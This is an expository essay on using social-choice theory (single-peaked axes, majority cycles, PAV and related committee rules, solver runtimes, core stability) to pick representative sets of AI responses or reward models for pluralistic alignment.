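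An ideal-point model makes a stronger assumption. It gives each annotator a position tᵢ on a line and each response a position x, and the score is −(x − tᵢ)². Multiplying this out gives −x² + 2tᵢx − tᵢ². The last term is the same for every response, so this is the formula above with q(x) = −x², f(x) = x and wᵢ = 2tᵢ. The −x² term gives responses in the middle a shared bonus, which guarantees single-peaked preferences. If the ideal-point model predicts held-out choices better than a model in which q can take any values, that is some evidence for an axis. A good fit without this comparison is not evidence, because the more flexible model might fit better.

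Another approach is to estimate how many different rankings lie behind a set of choices. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, mainly studied the choices of language models, but also analysed human answers to the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should sacrifice. Their method described the human answers as a mixture equivalent to about 2.6 rankings. This shows that one shared ranking is not enough, but the number of rankings is not the number of dimensions, since many different rankings can share an axis and two rankings can be enough to rule out a shared axis.

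### Majority cycles

A majority cycle is more informative because it proves that there is no axis, if the number of annotators is odd and their rankings have no ties. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) measured how often cycles occur in judgements of AI-generated graphic design. For each prompt, five professional designers ranked images from four models on one of nine criteria, such as typography or colour harmony, with 80 prompts per criterion.

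| Rankings of four options by five people | Share with a majority cycle |
|---|---|
| Graphic design, lowest criterion | 6.2% |
| Graphic design, highest criteria | 15.0% |
| Photo-style AI images | 6.0% |
| Sushi | 10.7% |
| Films | 14.6% |
| Random rankings | 21.1% |

Of the 720 sets of design rankings, 84 (12%) contained a cycle and so fit no axis. The other 88% may or may not fit one, because the absence of a cycle is only weak evidence of a shared axis. Five random rankings of four options avoid a cycle 79% of the time but share an axis only about 5% of the time.

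Zhu and colleagues interpret the low cycle rates as a sign that the designers share a weak common ranking and differ mostly through individual noise, rather than belonging to camps with incompatible tastes. Low cycle rates alone cannot establish this. If three designers rank the images one way and two rank them in reverse, the majority follows the three and there is no cycle. The designers' rankings were positively correlated on average, which makes such extreme opposition unlikely as a general pattern, but milder disagreement along an axis would also produce few cycles. It is also unclear how well these results apply to text, because images can differ in obvious technical quality, while CoVal's prompts concern contested values.

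In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that with three or more annotators, the probability of at least one majority cycle quickly approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. This might seem to rule out a single axis for long lists of responses. They also show that a reward model can represent the majority's preferences only if there are no cycles.

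However, the theorem assumes that annotators' rankings are drawn at random and that every possible ranking has some chance of appearing, though not necessarily an equal one. A population whose preferences follow an axis doesn't meet this assumption, because most rankings never occur in it. The theorem therefore shows what happens if preferences lack such structure, and whether they do is an empirical question. Liu and colleagues also prove that under these random rankings, a response that beats all others becomes increasingly rare, but such winners were common in the 15-candidate elections that Boehmer and Schaar built.

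### One prompt, many prompts and an axis with a meaning

To choose a committee of responses to one prompt, a developer needs an axis only for those responses. A default setting, reward model or written rule affects responses to many prompts, and people's preferences over these may follow no axis even if their preferences on every single topic do. Suppose a user wants caution on political questions and frankness on medical ones, and scores three default settings as follows:

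| Setting | Political questions | Medical questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Moderate | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Frank | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The user's preferences are single-peaked on each topic, with the peak at one end, but the moderate setting has the lowest total because it scores low on both topics. This can't happen if each further step away from a person's favourite lowers the score by more than the last. If the moderate setting scored 6 on each topic, its total would be 12, and the user would prefer it. So whether one axis works across prompts depends partly on how much less people like a moderate response than their favourite, which can't be determined from rankings of responses to separate prompts.

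Testing small groups of behaviours from a long list has a similar limitation. Elkind and colleagues note that a single-peaked profile stays single-peaked if we remove behaviours or annotators. So if four responses fit no axis, neither does any longer list that includes them. But smaller groups can fit an axis when the full list does not. For example, the rankings w, x, y, z and z, x, y, w share no axis, even though any three of the four behaviours fit one. CoVal's four responses to a prompt are a random selection from a larger set, so the full set might not fit an axis even if the four responses do.

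The algorithms work even if the axis has no meaning, but its meaning matters when a developer wants to predict reactions to behaviours that people haven't judged. Escoffier and colleagues give the example of five films on an axis, where it is natural to recommend the fourth to someone who likes the third and the fifth. A developer could similarly predict who would accept a newly written response, but would first have to place it on the axis. The developer can't do that from the order of the old responses without knowing what the axis measures.

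A meaningful axis also makes the selection easier to defend in public. A company can explain that it chose one cautious, one moderate and one outspoken setting, and people can argue about whether those are the right options. People would find it much harder to argue about a committee drawn from three places on an unexplained list.

Giving the axis a plausible name after the fact is weak evidence, since people are good at explaining almost any order. Suppose a researcher thinks an axis measures caution. People who haven't seen the rankings should then produce roughly the same order when they sort the responses by caution. New annotators' rankings should fit the axis about as well as the original ones. If the researcher rewrites a response to be more cautious without changing anything else, it should move along the axis in the expected direction. Changing only a quality that tends to accompany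 caution, such as length, should not move it in the same way.

An axis is also more useful if people's positions on it are stable. In PRISM-X, 92% of participants agreed that a short description they had written two years earlier of how they wanted AI to behave still reflected their preferences. This is somewhat encouraging, but general descriptions are probably more stable than judgements of particular responses.

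### How the choice of responses creates or destroys an axis

Whether a profile is single-peaked depends on the list of responses as well as on the people ranking them. A developer can always make a profile single-peaked by removing responses, if necessary until only two remain, because rankings of two responses are always single-peaked. Writing the responses to form a spectrum also makes a single-peaked profile more likely. Zhang and colleagues did this in their survey, and most people would probably rank their balanced response above at least one of the two that expressed opposite values.

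Small changes to the responses can stop preferences from following one axis. If the balanced response is badly written, some people who would have accepted it will rank it last, as in the example where everyone takes a point off the hedged answer. This may look like a preference for extremes when people only dislike the writing. Adding a response that differs in another way can have the same effect. If a developer adds a humorous answer to the six political ones, people who like humour may rank it first and others may rank it last, whatever they think about voicing opinions, and it may fit nowhere on the axis.

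Near-duplicate responses are also a problem, because people have no consistent reason to prefer one to another. Suppose a list contains three wordings of the same answer, and each of 17 annotators picks one of the three at random as the worst. There is a 99.7% chance that each wording is ranked last of the three by at least one annotator, in which case no single axis fits all the rankings. This can happen even if the annotators agree perfectly on how the wordings compare with every other response.

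Language models easily produce near-duplicates. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked models for 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended requests and measured how similar the responses were on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses to the same request exceeded 0.8. Using several models does not always add much variety. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the responses formed two clear groups, a large one that compared time to a river and a smaller one that compared it to a weaver.

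A developer who samples many responses may therefore get only a few distinct options. Merging similar responses before asking people to rank them would prevent arbitrary choices between wordings from hiding an axis. It would also make the committee more useful, since users gain little from choosing between three river metaphors.

Merging duplicates removes differences that hardly matter to anyone, while removing the humorous answer because it doesn't fit the axis may remove the response some people like best. If the developer keeps only responses that differ in how far they voice an opinion, the remaining rankings may well be single-peaked, and the algorithms will find the best committee from that list. But people who care more about tone, sources or religious context will have no way to express those preferences, so the committee can't represent their disagreement.

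## Whether computing time is what holds committee selection back

Finding the best committee takes almost no time for most of the feedback that developers now collect. There are six ways to choose two of the four responses to a CoVal prompt, so the dataset's 986 prompts give 5,916 committees to score. Even a list of 20 behaviours has at most 184,756 committees of any one size.

Exact selection by trying every committee is much slower for long lists. The Polis debate on Austrian climate law had roughly 1,000 statements, and there are about 8.3 trillion ways to choose five from 1,000. In general, trying every committee takes on the order of m^k steps for m behaviours and k places. *Computational Aspects of Multi-Winner Approval Voting* suggests that for PAV this growth is unavoidable in the worst case, even for small committees and even if every annotator approves only two behaviours. But real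 ballots may be much easier than the worst case.

### How long exact solvers take

Exact methods looked impractical in 2013, when *Achieving Fully Proportional Representation is Easy in Practice* reported timings for a free integer-programming solver on a machine with 1.5 gigabytes of memory. For Monroe's rule with 30 candidates, nine places and 200 voters, no run finished within a day, although there are only about 14 million possible committees.

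Nine years later, *How to Sample Approval Elections?* (2022) timed PAV with a modern commercial solver. It used data from 44 real participatory budgeting elections, in which residents vote on how to spend part of a city's budget, cut down to 50 projects and 1,000 voters each. A single processor core found the winning committee in under a second. Artificial elections with 100 candidates and 1,000 voters were just as quick when voters and candidates were points on a line or in a square and people approved whatever was close to them. The elections in a square were quick even though PAV is NP-hard in the plane. The slowest election, in which every voter approved each candidate independently with probability 0.3, took 25 minutes on 13 cores.

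*Map of Elections* (2024) found a similar pattern for rankings. The table shows average solving times for committees of ten under CC and under the rule that combines Borda scores with PAV's weights.

| How the rankings arise | CC | Borda scores with PAV's weights |
|---|---|---|
| One axis (two models) | 0.7–0.8 s | 3.6–12.2 s |
| Single-crossing | 0.9 s | 7.1 s |
| Circle | 1.1 s | 22.3 s |
| Group-separable (two models) | 1.2 s | 22.2–44.7 s |
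| Distance in a 20-dimensional cube | 2.8 s | 12.1 s |
| Distance on a high-dimensional sphere | 6.5 s | 1,614 s |
| One shared ranking plus noise | 8.6 s | 17.3 s |
| Completely random | 43.8 s | 155.7 s |

CC ran more than 50 times faster on rankings that follow an axis than on random ones, but even its slowest election took only two minutes. Computing time is a greater risk with the other rule, whose slowest election took five hours. *Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025) confirms that solvers tend to take longest on rankings that look random, and notes that other kinds of election might take even longer.

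Most real elections in *Map of Elections* were closer to random rankings than to unanimity, so a developer should not count on the fastest times in the table. But a company that chooses default settings or constitutional principles a few times a year can wait two minutes, or even five hours. The PAV experiments used at most 100 candidates. The longest Polis debates have ten times as many statements, and a solver might take too long on a list of that length if approvals had little structure.

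### When the options are all possible texts

When responses are free-form, a solver has no fixed list to choose from. *Generative Social Choice* handles this by using a language model to predict how much a given participant would like a given statement (a discriminative query) and to generate a new statement that as many people as possible in a given group would rate at or above a given level (a generative query).

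To select k statements for n participants, the process starts at the highest level of approval and looks for a statement that as many people as possible approve of at that level. If at least n/k people do, the statement joins the slate, and n/k of its supporters leave the pool because they are now represented. If no statement has enough support, the process lowers the required level and tries again. On abortion, this produced a slate of five statements, three of them clearly pro-choice and one clearly pro-life.

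If the queries work perfectly, the slate satisfies balanced justified representation. This means we can divide the n participants evenly among the k statements so that no group of n/k people could all reach some level of satisfaction with one new statement when all of them fall below that level with their assigned statements. Without the even division, a slate could include a statement for everybody's view without reflecting how common each view is. For example, if nine of ten people hold one view and the tenth holds the opposite view, a slate with one statement for each view would make opinion look evenly split.

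Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia's 2025 sequel to *Generative Social Choice* allows for errors in real queries. They prove that the guarantee weakens gradually as the predictions get worse and as the model fails to find better statements. They also replace the fixed number of statements with a limit on total length. With 200 participants and a limit of 100 words, a 25-word statement needs 50 supporters. Their system used GPT-4o for both kinds of query. On four datasets drawn from drug reviews and a Polis discussion about improving a city, it outperformed four simpler methods on satisfaction and proportionality.

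In this approach, most of the computing time goes into running the language model. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) considers systems that consult simulated people while a user waits for an answer, and notes that each generative query takes many calls to a model. An axis would not remove these calls, because a faster algorithm for choosing from a list doesn't help to write the list. Nor can anyone check that a slate is the best that could be drawn from all possible texts.

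### Fair committees without an exact winner

When an exact solver is too slow, a developer can use a faster rule. The simplest is greedy, or sequential, PAV, which repeatedly adds the behaviour that raises the PAV score most. On the six political answers it selects d, then b, then c, the same committee as exact PAV. Greedy CC selects d, b and f, which is optimal under CC.

Greedy rules can miss the best committee because they never remove an answer once they have chosen it. Suppose three answers lie on the axis p, q, r, and six annotators approve {p}, {p,q}, {p,q}, {q,r}, {q,r} and {r}. With two places to fill, greedy CC first picks the compromise q, which satisfies four annotators, and its second pick can satisfy only one more. The committee {p,r} satisfies all six.

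A greedy committee achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score under any Thiele rule, as *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (2014) notes. In practice it usually does much better. *Map of Elections* compared two greedy methods for the rule with Borda scores and PAV's weights. One adds candidates, and the other starts with all of them and removes the least useful. Both found an optimal committee in 239 of 480 elections, and their scores were close to optimal in the rest.

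However, a high score doesn't guarantee fairness. Avramidis and colleagues point out that greedy and approximate versions of PAV lose its strong guarantees. Greedy PAV can even fail basic justified representation, which requires only that no group of n/k annotators approves the same excluded behaviour while approving nothing in the committee.

Local search keeps the guarantee. It starts from any committee and swaps a member for a non-member whenever this raises the PAV score enough. Peters, Vaish and Yadav (2026), in *Finding Representative and Approximately Efficient Committees*, note that it is enough to make every swap that gains at least n/k² points. For basic justified representation, we can see why as follows:

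1. Suppose n/k annotators approve no member of the committee but all approve an excluded behaviour c. Adding c gains at least n/k points.
2. An annotator with t approved members loses 1/t points when one of those members leaves. If we add up the losses from removing each of the k members in turn, every annotator who approves any member therefore counts for exactly 1. The total is at most n − n/k.
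3. Removing the least valuable member therefore costs at most (n − n/k)/k = n/k − n/k² points.
4. Swapping that member for c gains at least n/k² points, so the search would not have stopped.

A longer version of the argument gives EJR+, the stronger condition under which larger groups get more than one member. The search also finishes quickly. The PAV score can't exceed n(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k), so the search makes at most k²(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) swaps, which is 292 for ten places. With 1,000 statements, there are at most 9,900 options for each swap. If the search made every improvement, however small, it could take more than polynomial time.

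The Method of Equal Shares also satisfies EJR+. It gives each annotator a budget of 1 and sets the price of each behaviour at n/k. Supporters split the price as evenly as their remaining budgets allow, and the method repeatedly buys the behaviour whose largest individual contribution is smallest. In the political example the price is 10/3. The six annotators who approve d buy it for about 0.56 each. The three who approve b have only 3 between them, so the method stops with one member and needs a further rule to fill the committee. If we raise every budget to about 1.22, just enough for the annotators to afford three behaviours, they buy d, c and b, the same committee that PAV selects.

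The table compares these rules. Most of it comes from Peters and colleagues, including the result that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than about 79% of the best PAV score unless P = NP. In 2020, Dudycz and colleagues found an algorithm that reaches this limit by solving a relaxed problem and rounding the solution. The second-to-last row shows Peters and colleagues' new algorithm, which rounds the solution of a different relaxation and then applies local search. The last column covers Pareto optimality, which fails if another committee gives someone more approved members and nobody fewer.

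| Method | Polynomial time | Fairness guarantee | Guaranteed share of the best PAV score | Pareto optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact PAV | On an axis, but not in general | EJR+ | 100% | Yes |
| Greedy PAV | Yes | Can fail justified representation | 63% | No |
| Local search | Yes | EJR+ | 67% | Weakly |
| Relaxation and rounding | Yes | Can fail justified representation | 79% | Yes |
| Rounding, then local search | Yes | EJR+ | 79% | Weakly |
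| Method of Equal Shares | Yes | EJR+ | – | No |

A committee is weakly Pareto optimal if no other committee is better for everyone, although another may be better for some people and worse for nobody. Full Pareto optimality rules out that second case too, and it is the main thing a developer gives up by not computing the exact winner. No known polynomial-time algorithm guarantees both EJR+ and full Pareto optimality for all approval profiles. When preferences are single-peaked along an axis, exact PAV provides both in polynomial time.

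### What alignment methods that select sets compute

Researchers who build sets of reward models for alignment have mostly not used CC or PAV. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a weighted set of reward models that reflects how annotators' opinions divide. If 70% of annotators prefer one response to another, reward models with 70% of the total weight should prefer it too, and the shares should match in this way for every pair of responses.

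Matching every share exactly is NP-hard, even for one prompt and even if the developer knows all the shares. For m responses, an exact solution with on the order of m² reward models always exists, but it is hard to find. An approximate match needs far fewer reward models. If we drew K annotators at random and built one reward model for each, the expected squared error for a pair on which a share p prefers the first response would be p(1 − p)/K, which is at most 1/(4K). So some set of 25 reward models has an average squared error of at most 0.01, or a typical error of at most ten percentage points.

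Their practical method builds the set one reward model at a time. It trains each new model on the errors that remain, then adjusts the weights. In their experiments, the resulting sets matched the split of opinion better than the best possible single reward model. The method doesn't need to know who made which comparison, so it suits most existing datasets. But very different populations can produce the same shares, as in the leaderboard example. A perfectly calibrated set might therefore contain no reward model that resembles any real group, and more computing time would not solve this.

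Haghtalab and colleagues choose from a list of models on a leaderboard. In each round, their algorithm picks a small group of models that represents many of the users whom earlier rounds left unsatisfied. Later rounds pick fewer models because fewer such users remain. For a committee of k models, each sampled user makes a number of comparisons roughly proportional to k.

One proof shows that, for a committee of k models, at most about 16/k of users prefer any one excluded model to the whole committee. That limit is 16% for a committee of 100 models, but with 16 or fewer it is 100% or higher and so guarantees nothing. The accompanying experiments gave much better results, but the guarantee is still too weak for the short lists that a company would offer as default settings.

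### When an axis decides whether a fair outcome exists

So far, an axis has only made it faster to find a committee. For some kinds of fairness, it can also determine whether a committee that is fair in that sense exists.

Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, study how to replace n rankings with k rankings that represent them, for example as a guide to training k reward models. The new rankings need not match anyone's actual ranking. They consider three kinds of proportionality:

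- **Positional:** if a behaviour is among the top three for half the annotators, it is among the top three in at least half the output rankings, and likewise for other ranks and shares.
- **Solid coalitions:** if a third of annotators have the same set of behaviours at the top, in any order, so do at least a third of the output rankings.
- **Pairwise:** if half the annotators prefer x to y, at least half the output rankings place x above y.

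The requirements are rounded down when the shares don't correspond to whole numbers of output rankings. Each of the first two can always be achieved in polynomial time, but the third can be impossible whenever k is at least 2 and n is at least k + 2.

The smallest case has four annotators and two output rankings. A preference that all four share must appear in both outputs (a strong requirement), and one that two or three share must appear in at least one (a weak requirement). The counterexample arranges 24 behaviours in four loops of six, with strong and weak requirements alternating around each loop. If the first output met none of the weak requirements in a loop, the second would have to meet all of them as well as the strong ones, and would therefore rank a behaviour above itself. So the first output must meet at least one weak requirement in every loop.

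All four annotators also prefer the losing side of any weak requirement in one loop to the winning side of any weak requirement in the next, and the fourth loop leads back to the first. So the first output ranks the winner in loop one above the loser, that loser above the winner in loop two, and so on until it ranks the loser in loop four above the winner in loop one. A ranking cannot contain such a cycle, so no two rankings can represent the four annotators.

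Such a conflict can't occur if the original rankings are single-peaked. In that case, a polynomial-time algorithm always finds an output that satisfies all three kinds of proportionality and contains only rankings that are single-peaked on the original axis. On single-crossing profiles, the pairwise and solid-coalition guarantees can be met together using only rankings that annotators submitted.

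An axis guarantees that a fair output exists, but one may nearly always exist without an axis, so it is unclear how often the guarantee matters in practice. For four annotators and two outputs, an exhaustive search found no counterexample with up to seven behaviours, and the 24-behaviour counterexample is highly artificial.

The core is a demanding fairness condition for committees. Any group of annotators may propose a number of behaviours proportional to its size, so a third of the annotators may propose a third as many behaviours as the committee has places. A committee is in the core if no group can propose a set that everyone in the group prefers to the whole committee.

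When annotators rank behaviours, the core can be empty. Suppose a committee of three must be chosen from six behaviours. Three annotators rank a, b and c above d, e and f, in the orders a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Three others rank d, e and f above a, b and c, in the same circular pattern. Any committee of three contains at most one behaviour from either a, b and c or d, e and f. If that behaviour is a, the second and third annotators both prefer c to everything in the committee. They are a third of the annotators, which entitles them to one of the three places, so they can object. The same happens if that behaviour is any of the other five.

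Pierczyński and Skowron (2021), in *Core-Stable Committees under Restricted Domains*, prove that the core is never empty when rankings are single-peaked or single-crossing, and they give a polynomial-time algorithm for finding a committee in it. A developer who wanted such a committee would have to use that algorithm, because familiar rules can choose committees outside the core even when rankings are single-peaked. In one of their examples with two places, Monroe's rule leaves out the middle candidate although two of the four voters rank it first.

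They also proved that the core is non-empty for approval ballots that satisfy candidate interval or voter interval. Whether this was true of all approval ballots remained a central open question until September 2026, when Becker, Greger and Peters (2026) proved that it is in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*. They also gave a polynomial-time algorithm for finding a committee in the core. The existence result has been verified in the proof assistant Lean. So an axis doesn't matter for existence with approval ballots, although it does with rankings.

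The proof uses payments as a certificate. Each annotator has a budget of 1, pays some of it towards committee members they approve, and keeps the rest in reserve. The reserve must be at least as large as the annotator's largest payment. No member may receive more than n/k in total, and the supporters of any excluded behaviour must hold less than n/k in reserve between them.

If such payments exist, the committee is in the core. Suppose a group prefers some other set of behaviours. Let each person in the group give their old payment to behaviours already in the committee and their whole reserve to each new one they approve. Everyone in the group gains at least one approved behaviour, and the reserve is at least as large as any payment, so each person pays at least 1. But each behaviour in the set receives at most n/k, and each new one receives less. The group therefore has too few people to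 claim that many places.

An axis still matters for guaranteeing both fractional Pareto optimality and basic justified representation. A committee is fractionally Pareto optimal if no lottery over committees gives someone more approved members on average and nobody fewer. Peters and colleagues report a 2026 counterexample by Jin and colleagues in which no committee has both properties. When preferences fit an axis, the exact PAV winner has both. Peters showed that no fractional committee can then score higher than the best real one. The winner is therefore fractionally Pareto optimal, because a lottery that was better for someone and worse for nobody would correspond to a fractional committee with a higher score.

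### How much does the exact winner matter?

The evidence mostly supports the objection that the exact winner matters much less than the choice of rule, the list of options and the people who take part. On the six political answers, AV, PAV and CC each select a different committee, while greedy and exact PAV agree. Changing one person's cut-off for approval changed the PAV winner, and filtering out inconsistent annotators reversed nearly a fifth of the majority verdicts in PluriHarms.

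Fairness conditions don't settle the choice between these committees, because all three are in the core. To show this, let each annotator with t approved committee members assign 1/(t + 1) to each of them and keep 1/(t + 1). For PAV's choice, {b,c,d}, the supporters of a, e and f then keep totals of 1, 1.33 and 1, well below n/k = 3.33, and no member receives more than 2.17. The same rule works for the other two committees. AV's choice passes narrowly, because the three annotators who approve b but no member of {c,d,e} keep a total of 3.

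This also suggests a reply to the objection. A developer who promises only a fair committee can include or exclude f (arguing for one side only) and publish a valid certificate either way. Promising the exact PAV winner commits them to {b,c,d}, and anyone with the ballots can check the result using the short proof that no committee scores above 11.5. Local search gives the developer more choice over the result than exact selection does, because different starting committees can lead to different results.

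A developer could also remove this freedom by announcing a greedy rule and a way to break ties before collecting any ballots, so that outsiders could rerun the selection. Neither this nor exact selection prevents the developer from leaving an unwelcome behaviour off the list.

Computing the winning committee exactly also doesn't stop annotators from manipulating the result, even when their approvals fit an axis. Suppose one of the four who approve {c,d,e} prefers e, the clear opinion, to c, the balanced account. If that annotator approves only e, the score of {b,c,d} falls from 11.5 to 10, and {b,d,e} wins with 10.5. The annotator gets e instead of c, and the others' approvals are still enough to elect d.

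*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that limits how far a group can sway the outcome by misreporting its preferences. When two groups are almost equal in size, standard training can give the slightly larger group its favourite response every time, so a tiny shift in reported preferences can reverse the outcome. The proposed method instead gives each response a probability that reflects the share of people who like it best, as far as pairwise comparisons reveal it. A group can still gain by misreporting, but its size limits how likely it can make its favourite response. This protection relies on randomising between responses, which a fixed committee does not do.
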